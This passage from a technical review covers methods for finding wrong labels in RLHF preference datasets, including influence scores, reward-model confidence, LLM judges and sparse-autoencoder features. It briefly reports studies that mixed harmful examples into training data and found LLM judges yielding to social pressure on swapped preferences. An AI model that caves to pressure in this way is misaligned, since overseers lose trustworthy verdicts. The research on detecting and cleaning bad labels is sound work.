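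DataInf, an approximation that Kwon and colleagues published in 2023, avoids building the matrix. Let v_j be the gradient of training pair j. DataInf treats the Hessian as the average of the matrices v_j v_jᵀ and adds a small constant λ along the diagonal, known as damping, so that an inverse exists. It then inverts each of these simple matrices separately and averages the results:

H⁻¹ ≈ (1/nλ) Σ_j [I − v_j v_jᵀ / (λ + v_jᵀv_j)],

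where n is the number of training pairs and I is the identity matrix. Substituting this into the influence formula, with g for the validation gradient, gives

I(i) ≈ −(1/nλ) Σ_j [g·v_i − (g·v_j)(v_j·v_i) / (λ + v_j·v_j)].

Only dot products between gradients remain, but the result is approximate because an average of inverses differs from the inverse of an average. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, note that the worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in the largest layer, so the method suits small adapters. They also adapt the method to DPO by replacing the reward model's loss with the DPO loss. Their scores mostly matched their intuitions about hand-picked examples, but they did not test the scores by retraining.

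Storage is the next obstacle, because one gradient takes up 160 MB and 100,000 of them would fill 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues compress each gradient by shuffling its entries, multiplying each by +1 or −1 at random, and summing the results within 65,536 bins. Every gradient gets the same shuffle and the same signs. In a dot product between two compressed gradients, the products of matching entries therefore keep their value, while the products of different entries in the same bin have random signs and largely cancel. This shrinks each gradient to 256 KB and the whole set to 24.4 GB.

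With 100,000 training pairs and 1,000 validation pairs, computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing the scores took another 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours, because it cannot store the gradients and has to compute them at least twice. Compression hardly affected the detection results below. With the gradients stored, trying another validation set of 1,000 pairs would take about seven minutes at the same speed.

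### Detecting planted biases

To measure detection power, Min and colleagues planted errors in two training sets of 15,000 pairs each from Anthropic-HH. For length bias, they took a fifth of the pairs and made every label favour the longer response, which reversed 6.56% of the labels in the full set. For sycophancy bias, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how sycophantic each response was, then reversed 4.17% of the labels in the set, all from pairs where the preferred response was slightly less sycophantic. The validation sets contained 2,629 pairs in which the shorter response was preferred and 171 in which the less sycophantic response was preferred.

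They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unflipped one. A ranking no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

| Ranking method | AUC, length bias | AUC, sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's low confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
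| Entropy of the reward model's prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the validation pairs | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance to the nearest validation pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The two distance methods compare the model's internal activations on each training pair with those on the validation pairs. None of the four alternatives did much better than chance.

Even with an AUC of 0.8, the expert has to read many labels. To catch 80% of the length flips, the auditor has to accept a false-alarm rate of 34%. That means judging about 5,500 labels to find 787 of the 984 flips, or seven verdicts for each flip found, compared with 15 for random inspection. For sycophancy the false-alarm rate is 51%, and finding 500 of the 625 flips takes about 7,800 verdicts, which yields only 1.5 times as many flips per verdict as random inspection. These figures probably understate the method's precision,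 because Anthropic-HH already contained many wrong labels before the flips were added, and those were scored as good.

Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick the more helpful response in each pair, after showing them three examples. At the same false-alarm rate, influence scores had 5.3% more detection power than GPT-4o for length bias and 14.8% more for sycophancy. Compared with Gemini, they had 25.6% more for length bias and 11.9% more for sycophancy, and giving Gemini up to 50 examples did not improve its results. Both models date from 2024, and a stronger model could plausibly close the narrowest gap. The comparison also favours influence scores because they used up to 2,629 validation pairs chosen to expose the bias.

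The paper leaves out the simplest check for length bias, which is to flag every label that favours the longer response. That rule would catch every flip, since all the flips favour the longer response, but it would also flag well over half of the other labels, giving an AUC of roughly 0.65 to 0.7. The influence score does better, so it must reflect more than the direction of the length difference.

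Planted errors also stand out in other kinds of data. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) flipped 20% of the labels in one class of a medical imaging dataset, and the mislabelled images consistently had higher influence scores.

### Errors that were already in the data

Real labeling errors may not follow the rule an experimenter uses to plant errors, so Min and colleagues repeated the ranking on the original Anthropic-HH labels. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, judged the 100 labels ranked most harmful and 100 random ones without seeing which response the original annotator had preferred.

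| Validation set | Wrong among top 100 | Wrong among random 100 | Enrichment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter response preferred | 47 | 13 | 3.6 (2.1 to 6.3) |
| Less sycophantic response preferred | 55 | 33 | 1.7 (1.2 to 2.3) |

The sycophancy ranking found more errors but had a smaller advantage over random selection, because a third of the randomly selected labels from that training set were also wrong. Many of the length errors were serious. When one user asked whom to call after being locked out of a car, the label favoured a long explanation of how to get a jump-start through an app over a response that suggested the manufacturer's roadside assistance number.

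Of the top 100 labels in the length ranking, 38 were correct and another 15 were ties, so the expert still has to read each pair. The survey also covers less than 1% of the training set and doesn't show how quickly errors become less common further down the ranking.

Influence scores can also show that annotators are using different criteria. Min and colleagues simulated a non-expert who labelled 8,218 pairs from HelpSteer2 and an expert who labelled 432. Both gave responses the same marks for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but weighted the four qualities differently. A classifier learned which combinations of marks separated the non-expert's helpful labels from the harmful ones, and the non-expert adopted its weights as a new labelling rule. Agreement with the expert, initially about 73%, rose by 15.8%. Real annotators seldom follow a fixed formula, but the same approach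 could help an auditor to spot someone who treats longer responses as more helpful.

### Choosing the validation set

The detection results depend heavily on which pairs are in the validation set. When Min and colleagues replaced the pairs that favoured the shorter response with pairs that favoured the longer one, the AUC for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.202, about as far below chance (0.5) as the original was above it.

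The two-parameter example shows why. Suppose the better response in the validation pair is one unit more relevant and one unit longer. The validation gradient becomes (−0.1, −0.1), so the loss now falls when b rises. The labels that favour padding drop from +3.3 to −0.7 and look helpful, while the five correct labels for shorter responses rise from −10 to +2.0 and become the most suspicious in the dataset. With one validation pair of each type, the labels that favour padding score +1.3, down from +3.3 with the original pair alone. Min and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined their two sets. The combined set detected the bias less well than the targeted set did.

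A score built for one bias can also miss another. If we add a third parameter to the example, c × flattery, and the two validation responses are equally flattering, the validation gradient is zero in the third position. A label that is wrong only because the annotator liked being flattered then gets a score of zero, however much damage it does elsewhere. In a real model the features overlap, so the score will rarely be exactly zero, but the auditor will learn little about flattery from it. The auditor needs validation pairs for each suspected problem and has no protection against problems that nobody suspected.

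The validation set doesn't have to be large, since detection of length bias stopped improving at about 50 pairs and detection of sycophancy at about 100. Min and colleagues built their length set without expert verdicts, by keeping the pairs from existing crowd labels in which the annotator had preferred the shorter response. An auditor who wanted 50 such pairs with expert verdicts would have to judge about 116, since the shorter response won in 43% of the pairs in Min and colleagues' source data.

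The validation pairs have to resemble the training data. With 145 validation pairs from HelpSteer2, again chosen because the better response was shorter, the AUC on Anthropic-HH fell to 0.620, about the same as the AUC from ranking by the reward model's confidence. The prompts in Anthropic-HH are mostly plain questions, while those in HelpSteer2 range from "c#" to long sets of instructions, and HelpSteer2's responses were written by newer models. An auditor who uses a trusted validation set from another project could lose most of the method's advantage.

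A random slice of the training data doesn't work as a validation set either if its labels contain the same errors, even though it closely resembles the rest of the data. Training has already minimised the loss on data of that kind, so the validation gradient is close to zero and the scores are mostly sampling noise. In the example, a validation set with the same mixture of labels as the training set would give every label a score of exactly zero. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* points out that the standard method treats the validation set as an oracle. The ranking therefore can't reveal annotators' mistakes that are also in the validation set.

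### Reliability in large models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) calculated influence scores for models with up to 52 billion parameters, so model size no longer prevents the calculation. The scores are harder to verify, because the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards around it, and neither is certain for a large neural network.

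The standard test is the linear datamodeling score, which *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines in detail. The tester draws random subsets of the training data, retrains the model on each, and measures the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results. The test can take a hundred or more training runs, so researchers usually run it on small models. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) used 100 retrained copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) trained 270 models with only 67 million parameters each to check its results.

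Scores that pass such a test may not predict the size of an effect, as *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* acknowledges. They can also miss groups of redundant examples that matter only together. Even in the two-parameter example, the summed scores of ten labels that favour padding predict that deleting them would lower the validation loss by 0.33, but the true figure is 0.41. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small models on controlled splits of the data. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but did not always have the property under study.

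Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report the most pessimistic results for larger models in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They mixed 20 harmful examples into the training data of two models with about 7 billion parameters each, then checked whether the top-scoring example for a harmful response was one of the 20. When half the data was harmful, DataInf was right 92.5% of the time for both models. When only 8% was harmful, it was right 7.3% of the time for one model and 10.0% for the other, about as often as a random pick would be. A simpler method, comparing the models' internal representations of the texts, was right at least 96% of the time.

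One of their three explanations is damping. With millions of parameters and a λ that is large compared with most of the Hessian's entries, the inverse is close to the identity matrix divided by λ, and the score reduces to a comparison of gradients. In the two-parameter example, a damping of 0.1 lowers the scores of the labels for padding from 3.3 to 0.9 and those of the labels for the less relevant response from 2.5 to 1.5, so the more damaging group drops to second place.

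Another explanation is that gradients are unstable as training converges, so the scores' accuracy varied between checkpoints. Finally, they argue that changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour, because harmless and harmful training data moved the parameters by the same distance (0.13) but had very different effects on safety. This last argument is weaker, because movements of equal length can go in different directions, and the validation gradient is meant to distinguish those directions.

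Min and colleagues had more success with errors that were just as rare, for reasons that are unclear. It may have helped that they combined the gradients of many validation pairs, whereas Li, Zhao and colleagues looked for the best match to one response at a time. Preference data may also suit the method better. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) found that the similarity of two gradients is determined by the format of the answer, not the content of the task. A preference pair contrasts two responses to the same prompt, so any format they share should partly cancel out. Differences in length or layout would remain, so an auditor looking for factual errors could easily end up with a list of long answers.

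Tests of whether the top-ranked examples look relevant also give mixed results. In *LoRIF* (2026), a language model rated the top training example for each of 1,000 queries on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.04 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.91 for one with 70 billion. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that gradient methods do better than plain word matching on some benchmarks and worse on others.

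*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports the closest test to a real audit. It used OLMo 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters that its developers had trained with DPO on 378,341 preference pairs. GPT-4o had graded the responses, so the errors were not made by people. The trained model sometimes complied with harmful requests if they came with a harmless formatting instruction. Xiao and Aranguri used 150 examples of this behaviour as a validation set and ranked all the pairs with LESS, which compares gradients without using the Hessian. The ranking cost about $320 in computation, compared with $500 for having a language model judge every pair.

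They then deleted the top-ranked pairs and retrained the model.

| Pairs deleted | Harmful responses, top-ranked pairs deleted | Harmful responses, random pairs deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| 12,000 | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| 30,000 | 5.8% | 6.7% |

The original model gave a harmful response 7.6% of the time. Deleting the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs, less than 1% of the data, halved that rate, so some of them caused the behaviour. Deleting 30,000 gave a worse result than deleting 12,000. The results of random deletion vary so much that the result for 30,000 was barely distinguishable from them. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient comparisons become noisy for pairs that are less similar to the validation examples. An auditor should therefore work down the ranking in batches and stop when a batch's error rate is no higher than a random sample's.

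## Other ways to rank suspicious labels

Influence scores require a gradient for every training pair and a validation set that targets the right problem. Several simpler scores need neither, and most measure how strongly a model's prediction contradicts the annotator's choice.

### Confidence, loss and margin

If a reward model scores the preferred response d points above the rejected one, the margin is d, the model's confidence in the label is σ(d), and the loss is −log σ(d). For example, a margin of −3.3 gives a confidence of about 4% and a loss of 3.3. All three measures rank the labels in the same order, so an auditor needs only one of them.

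*RE-PO* (2025), a training method that estimates how likely each label is to be right, gave one label a probability of about 3.7%. The prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 and no other text. The preferred response began with the correct number, 13, but continued with a long series of extra problems and solutions, many of them wrong.

The score depends on which model computes it. A model trained on the labels for a long time may have memorised the incorrect ones. The auditor can avoid this by scoring each label with a model trained only on other labels. A model trained on none of the dataset can't have memorised its labels either, but its scores may not account for the annotators' instructions.

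Song and colleagues tracked the loss while training a language model with DPO on Anthropic-HH, showing it each pair once. After 100 training steps, labels judged wrong in their audit had almost the same loss as labels that passed. By step 1,200, the labels judged wrong had an average loss of 0.95, compared with 0.54 for a clean sample. The model ranked the two responses as labelled in 41% of the suspect pairs and 71% of the clean ones.

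Ranking labels by their loss at step 600 gave an AUC of 0.706, somewhat better than the 0.657 of the more elaborate method that Song and colleagues propose. They object that this loss is available only after the training run that the audit should inform. That is a drawback if training is expensive, but a developer who can afford a trial run could use its losses to clean the data before the final one.

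A high loss can also mean that the pair is a close call. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) predicted preferences with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. The paper reports that keeping only the probe's most confident predictions barely improved their precision. On Anthropic-HH, the probe's mistakes were concentrated in pairs whose two responses were similar in length, where the preference was most subjective.

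The auditor also has to decide how much of the ranking to treat as suspect. For one method they compared, Yeh and Li trained eight models on the dataset with different random seeds, averaged the models' margins, and tried treating the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% as wrong. If 13% of labels are bad, flagging 40% gives a precision of at most 33%, even with a perfect ranking.

### Using a language model as a judge

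An auditor can also have a language model read each pair and judge it against written criteria. Yeh and Li had GPT-4o score both responses from 1 to 10, in random order. They flagged the label if the rejected response scored higher. They estimate this costs about $350 for the 160,000 pairs in Anthropic-HH.

Judges are least reliable when the responses are close in quality. Yeh and colleagues note that GPT-4 can split its choices about evenly over repeated trials when the difference is subtle. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) used this inconsistency to identify ambiguous entries in Anthropic-HH by having GPT-4 relabel entries four times. An auditor could set these pairs aside as probable ties instead of counting them as errors.

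Combining several reward models makes the flags less sensitive to one model's quirks. Yeh and Li used six public reward models and flagged a label when more than half of them scored the rejected response higher. Suppose each model has 80% detection power and a 20% false-alarm rate, and 13% of labels are bad. One model's flags would have a precision of 37%. If the six models erred independently, a majority of at least four would have 90% power, a false-alarm rate of 1.7% and a precision of 89%. Requiring all six to agree would nearly eliminate false alarms but reduce power to 26%. Real reward models often learn from similar data, so their errors overlap and voting helps less.

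Yeh and Li examined 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that the committee had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions that included no product data, and some of the labels were correct. The committee can therefore flag a pair that isn't worth training on even when its label is correct. Because their benchmark had no verified labels, they could not measure the detection power or false-alarm rate of any of the 13 cleaning methods.

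### Comparing a pair with its neighbours

In one pair from Anthropic-HH, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether it is safe to drive. The response labelled as better suggests trying to drive as a test, while the other recommends taking the bus. In a similar pair, a user wants help cheating their way out of a drink-driving charge, and the response labelled as better is a refusal. The first label looks more suspicious next to the second, because the annotators seem to have applied opposite standards.

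In July 2026, Song and colleagues at Google published a method that searches for such contradictions automatically. It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters.

1. An embedding model converts each prompt into a numerical vector. For each pair, the auditor finds the 15 others with the most similar prompts.
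2. A language model reads the conversation and both responses in random order. The auditor records the log probability that it gives to the annotator's choice.
3. The auditor repeats this 15 times, each time putting one neighbour and its label at the start of the prompt as an example.
4. The auditor averages the 15 changes in log probability and compares the average with those of the neighbours.
5. Labels with unusually low or unusually high results go on to an LLM arbitrator, together with the neighbour that reduced their probability the most.

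In symbols, let Δ_ij be the change in the log probability of label i after the model has seen neighbour j:

Δ_ij = log P(label i | neighbour j) − log P(label i).

Let e_i be the average of Δ_ij over the 15 neighbours. The normalised score is

A_i = (e_i − μ_i) / σ_i,

where μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of e over the pair and its neighbours.

To keep the numbers small, suppose the drink-driving pair has only four neighbours and the model gives the pair's label a probability of 40% when given only that pair.

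| Example shown first | Probability of the recorded label | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | |
| Neighbour A | 20% | −0.69 |
| Neighbour B | 10% | −1.39 |
| Neighbour C | 32% | −0.22 |
| Neighbour D | 44% | +0.10 |

The average change is −0.55. If the same calculation gives the four neighbours averages of 0.10, −0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, the mean of all five is −0.07 and their standard deviation is 0.25, so the normalised score is −1.9. The flagged label goes to the arbitrator, along with neighbour B. If the neighbours' averages had all been close to −0.55, the score would have been close to zero, because examples would lower the probability of every label on that topic.

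A label with a low score looks ordinary on its own but conflicts with its neighbours. In Anthropic-HH, labels scoring below −0.6 had an average log probability of about −1.8 on their own, close to the dataset's average, and −3.27 after one example. These correspond to typical probabilities of 17% and 4%.

High scores are also suspicious, because a label's probability can rise sharply and still be low. If an example raises it from 2% to 10%, the log probability increases by 1.6, but the label is still probably wrong according to the model. Without an example, labels with scores above 0.6 had an average log probability of −3.67, or a typical probability of 2.5%. A simple confidence score could find many of these labels without using any neighbours.

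Song and colleagues report that ranking labels by the model's probability alone missed 965 of 968 contradictions of the low-score type. This shows that neighbours add information, but the comparison is biased against ranking by probability. A label that already looks very improbable cannot fall much further, so the low-score group consists mostly of labels that such a ranking would not flag.

The method tests neighbours one at a time, although their effects could depend on one another. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, would account for this by averaging each neighbour's contribution over all possible sets of the others. With 15 neighbours there are 32,768 sets, so Song and colleagues estimated the values for 200 targets by sampling. The simple scores had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with these estimates, which were themselves noisy (two halves of the sample correlated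 at only 0.73). This suggests that the simple scores approximate Shapley values well, but it doesn't show that low-scoring labels are wrong.

### The audit of Anthropic-HH

Song and colleagues scored all 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic-HH in 9.7 GPU-hours. They flagged the 8,500 labels (5.3%) with scores furthest from the median and used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro as the arbitrator. It confirmed a contradiction in 41% of the comparisons but sometimes attributed it only to the neighbour, so the share of flagged labels it found at fault was lower, at 32.4%, compared with 14.9% for random labels.

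The errors included labels that favoured dangerous advice, invented facts, needless refusals, condescending replies and responses cut off in mid-sentence.

A smaller audit took about 350 labels from each of several groups.

| Group of labels | Share at fault |
|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 32.1% |
| Highest scores | 36.6% |
| Random | 19.7% |
| Never flagged | 12.0% |

In this audit, the enrichment was 1.6 for the lowest scores and 1.9 for the highest, a little less than the 2.2 in the main audit. The method also produces an outgoing score, which measures how a pair changes the probabilities of other pairs' labels. On Anthropic-HH, labels with the highest or lowest outgoing scores were at fault no more often than random ones.

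Even among labels with scores near zero, the arbitrator found about 11% wrong, so most wrong labels are not in the tails. If 14.9% of all 160,800 labels are wrong by the arbitrator's standard, the total is about 24,000. The method flagged 2,750 of these, so its estimated detection power is about 11%.

Cost is easier to compare than detection power, because several of the methods have published figures for Anthropic-HH.

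| Score | Cost for about 160,000 pairs |
|---|---|
| Language model's confidence, no training | 0.65 A100 GPU-hours |
| Loss after 600 steps of DPO | 8.4 to 12.4 A100 GPU-hours |
| Comparison with 15 neighbours | 9.7 A100 GPU-hours, plus 8,500 arbitrator calls |
| Votes of six public reward models | under 24 H200 GPU-hours |
| Average margin of eight trained models | under 64 H200 GPU-hours |
| GPT-4o as judge of every pair | about $350 |

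(The H200 is a newer and faster chip than the A100, so their hours are not equivalent.)

Having a language model judge every pair would cost $350, so an auditor who trusts the model has little reason to check only 5% of the dataset, although Song and colleagues emphasise that judging every pair would take 19 times as many calls. The method is more useful when verdicts come from human experts. Experts who agreed with the arbitrator would need about three verdicts to find each bad label among the flagged ones, compared with nearly seven in a random sample.

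Like comparisons between annotators, the method is poor at catching mistakes that most annotators share. The few correct labels would then contradict their neighbours, and the method would be less likely to flag the wrong ones around them.

### Similar answers with opposite grades

HelpSteer2 needs a different version of the method because its annotators graded individual responses from 0 to 4. Song and colleagues started with 8,433 responses graded 4 for helpfulness and used the outgoing score to flag 344 of them. When shown as examples, the flagged responses made other top-graded responses on similar topics unusually improbable.

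They then looked for similar responses to similar prompts with a grade of 0 or 1 and found 70 pairs. The arbitrator confirmed inconsistent grading in 18 of them (25.7%), compared with 5.7% of unflagged control pairs.

In one confirmed case, a student asked for studies of systems for reporting road problems. The response listed five sources that Song and colleagues could not verify, yet an annotator gave it a 4. A response to a similar request also contained unverifiable research claims and received a 1. The first annotator may have been impressed by the fluent, orderly list of sources.

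Without the outgoing score, the same search would have produced 2,610 pairs. If the 2,540 unflagged pairs contain contradictions at the control group's rate of 5.7%, there are about 145 among them, and the 18 confirmed contradictions are roughly a ninth of the combined total. This estimate is very uncertain because the control group was so small.

### How reliable are LLM arbitrators?

All these rates depend on a language model's verdicts because no new human annotators checked the flagged labels. Gemini and the two other arbitrators, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, all agreed on only 48% of pairs in the test split.

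Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to how strict each model was. The three did find contradictions at different rates, in 38%, 35% and 25% of pairs. But if strictness were the only difference, every contradiction that the strictest model found would also count as one for the other two. All three would then agree on about 87% of pairs. If they gave independent verdicts at those rates, they would agree on 33%. The actual 48% is much closer to the figure for independent verdicts, so the models must also disagree about which labels are wrong. (Flagged pairs are harder than average, so agreement across the whole dataset could be higher.)

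A single arbitrator isn't perfectly consistent either. When Gemini judged pairs a second time, with its output randomness set to the minimum, it repeated its verdict on 90 of 99 pairs from Anthropic-HH and 36 of 45 from HelpSteer2.

The strongest support for the verdicts is that other models also tend to reject the labels the arbitrators call wrong. Song and colleagues had three models choose the better response in each test pair.

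| Test labels | Share on which each model disagreed with the label |
|---|---|
| All | 35% to 39% |
| Flagged, but cleared by Gemini | 53% to 61% |
| Confirmed wrong by Gemini | 73% to 83% |
| Confirmed wrong by all three arbitrators | 87% to 95% |

The arbitrator's decisions clearly add information, since models disagreed with the confirmed errors much more often than with the flagged labels it cleared. However, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, models that learned from similar data may share preferences that people don't. Losses during DPO training have a similar limitation. If a model keeps lowering the probability of a preferred response, the label conflicts with what the model has learned from the rest of the data, but it could be a sincere minority preference rather than a mistake.

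The arbitrator may also apply different rules than the annotators did. Its instructions gave harmlessness priority over helpfulness, even for pairs from the helpfulness half of Anthropic-HH.

Showing an arbitrator the recorded label may affect its verdict as well. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether fifteen language models used as judges would detect that their stated preference had been swapped. They nearly always did when their earlier reasoning was still in the prompt, but missed more than half of the swaps when it was gone. Under explicit social pressure, they almost always went along with the swap. People missed 91% of swaps, so asking annotators to confirm their old labels is a weak check.

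Song and colleagues show their arbitrator which response the annotator chose. Their experiment differs from Wu's because the arbitrator is judging someone else's choice, but hiding the label would still be safer. The auditor could ask the arbitrator to pick the better response or call a tie, then compare its answer with the label. The auditor could then correct for the arbitrator's mistakes as they would for a human expert's.

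### Using a reward model's internal features

A reward model's score doesn't show why a response scored high or low. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) look inside the model for patterns related to safety and use them to find suspicious labels. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the reward model's internal activations using at most 64 features at a time from a dictionary of 16,384. This limit tends to produce features that a person can interpret, such as one that responds to insults or one that responds to refusals of illegal requests.

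To find the features related to safety, Shi and colleagues compared each feature's total activity in preferred responses, h⁺, with its total in rejected ones, h⁻:

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is a constant that stops rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative values for their relevance to safety, and 32 received the top rating. On a random sample of 500 features, its ratings matched those of human annotators more than 80% of the time.

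Each response's score is then the activity of its safe features minus that of its unsafe ones, divided by its length in tokens (words or parts of words). The pair's score is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. Suppose the preferred response has 10 units of safe activity and 60 of unsafe activity over 50 tokens, while the rejected one has 80 units of safe activity and 20 of unsafe activity over 40 tokens. The responses score −1.0 and +1.5, so the pair scores −2.5, which makes its label suspicious.

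In one low-scoring pair, a user wanted to exploit someone's personal information without getting caught, and the label favoured advice on avoiding detection over a warning. Correct labels can also score low. When another user asked how to "poison the atmosphere in a story", the label sensibly favoured writing advice over a refusal to discuss poisoning, but the pair scored −1.39. Removing many pairs like this could teach a model to refuse harmless requests.

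Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring pairs and retrained the reward models. Removing 4% raised accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger one. Removing a random 4% gave 93.0% and 94.3%, and removing the 4% with the smallest reward margins gave 92.8% and 94.5%. For the smaller model, using GPT-4o-mini's scores to select pairs for removal gave 92.6%.

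The gain for the smaller model is hard to distinguish from chance, because its accuracy after random removals ranged from 91.2% to 93.0%. The gain also disappeared when the features came from layer 4 of the network instead of layer 12. The evidence for the larger model is better, because its accuracy at all five removal rates tested, from 2% to 10%, was higher than after any random removal.

Training the autoencoder and extracting the features took about 15 GPU-hours on a consumer graphics card, not counting the reward models. Shi and colleagues did not have anyone check how many of the removed labels were wrong, so the method's precision and detection power are unknown. They tested it only for safety, and an auditor looking for factual errors or length bias would need to find different features.

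## Deleting, flipping, relabelling or down-weighting

After a check flags a pair, the auditor can delete it, flip its label, relabel it or down-weight it. Down-weighting multiplies the pair's loss by a number below 1, so the pair changes the model less.

### When each response pays

Let c be the probability that the flagged label is correct and q the probability that it is wrong. The two add up to less than 1 if some pairs are ties. On average, the label pushes the model in the right direction with strength

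m = c − q,

which is 1 for a label that is certainly correct, −1 for one that is certainly wrong, and 0 for one that could equally well be either.

Each pair also pushes the model in directions that depend on its particular wording. This noise is about the same size whether the label is right or wrong, and because random pushes partly cancel, the noise from N pairs grows only like √N. If the average pair in the rest of the dataset has strength s, N pairs give a signal of Ns, and the square of the signal-to-noise ratio is Ns². Adding one flagged pair changes this to

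(Ns + m)² / (N + 1) ≈ Ns² + s(2m − s).

The flagged pair therefore helps only if m is greater than s/2. Flipping the label turns m into −m, so a flipped pair helps only if m is less than −s/2. Between these two limits, the model learns more without the pair.

If there are no ties and a share p of the other labels is wrong, then m = 1 − 2q and s = 1 − 2p, which gives a simple rule:

- Keep the label if q is below 1/4 + p/2.
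- Flip it if q is above 3/4 − p/2.
- Delete the pair otherwise.

With 13% of the other labels wrong, the auditor should keep a label if its probability of being wrong, q, is below 31.5%, flip it if q is above 68.5%, and delete it if q is in between. Flipping reduces the number of wrong labels once q passes 50%, but deletion is still better until q reaches 68.5%.

Down-weighting can work better than all three. The best weight, relative to an ordinary pair, is m/s. If this is negative, the auditor should flip the label first. A label with a 25% chance of being wrong gets a weight of 0.68. However, the auditor needs a good estimate of q to set the weight, and most checks only rank labels.

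An expert verdict raises m to 1 on any pair that has a right answer. Verdicts add the most on pairs that the auditor would otherwise delete. A verdict on one of these is worth about 1.7 ordinary pairs, compared with 0.7 on a random pair.

The rule assumes that errors are scattered and that the model learns about the same thing from every pair. If the flagged errors all favour longer responses, they don't cancel out, and deletion becomes worthwhile at a lower error rate.

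### A flagged hundred

The 100 labels that Min and colleagues ranked as most harmful for length bias included 47 wrong labels, 38 correct ones and 15 ties. In their random sample, 13 labels were wrong and 69 were correct, so s is 0.56. For each outcome, the last column of the table gives the number of ordinary pairs that would have the same effect on the squared signal-to-noise ratio.

| Response | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Expert verdicts | Worth in ordinary pairs |
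|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 38 | 47 | 0 | −132 |
| Flip all | 47 | 38 | 0 | −68 |
| Delete all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip all, with a weight of 0.16 | 47 | 38 | 0 | +3 |
| Relabel all, delete the ties | 85 | 0 | 100 | +219 |

Flipping all 100 pairs corrects 47 labels and spoils 38, a net gain of nine. That is better than leaving them alone, but the resulting labels are still so close to random that the model would learn more without these pairs. Deleting them loses 38 good labels. Having an expert inspect every pair corrects all 47 errors and keeps the good labels, but it takes 100 verdicts, or 2.1 per correction.

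Even the gain of nine is uncertain. Of the 85 labels that weren't ties, 55% were wrong (95% interval about 45% to 66%), so flipping the labels on another hundred pairs like these could easily increase the number of bad labels.

Collecting new crowd answers is a cheaper way to relabel. If a second annotator errs on 13% of pairs, replacing all 85 flagged labels with that person's answers would leave about 11 wrong. The true number would probably be higher, because flagged pairs tend to be harder than average.

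### Flipping by a vote of reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to flip labels on a large scale in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic-HH, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the ten margins for every pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected response higher on average even though they had trained on these labels.

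To interpret the margins, they sorted the validation pairs by average margin, divided them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label each pair.

| Group of 500 pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label | Response under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest margins | 16.4% | Flip |
| Margins near zero | 54.4% | Delete |
| Highest margins | 95.6% | Keep |

If GPT-4's answers are right, flipping the lowest group would correct 418 labels and make 82 correct ones wrong. Many of the pairs with margins near zero have no clear right label. In one, a user wants help with a running routine, and the two responses ask what kind of running and what kind of program the user has in mind. The average margin was 0.003.

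Wang and colleagues then split the training data into ten equal groups by margin and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest-margin groups ranked validation pairs less accurately than chance, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. Flipping the labels in the two lowest-margin groups improved the models trained on them.

This result is partly circular. The ten models were trained on the whole dataset, so flipping the labels that contradicted their vote made the lowest groups agree with the majority of the data. A model trained on the flipped labels then does well on validation labels that follow the same majority. If most annotators prefer padded answers, the models' vote will reverse some correct labels that favour short ones.

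Results on the full dataset depend on which validation labels are used. Reward models trained without flipping scored higher on the original labels than those trained with it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the validation labels contain the same kinds of error as the training labels. When validated on GPT-4's labels, the models trained with flipping were steadier.

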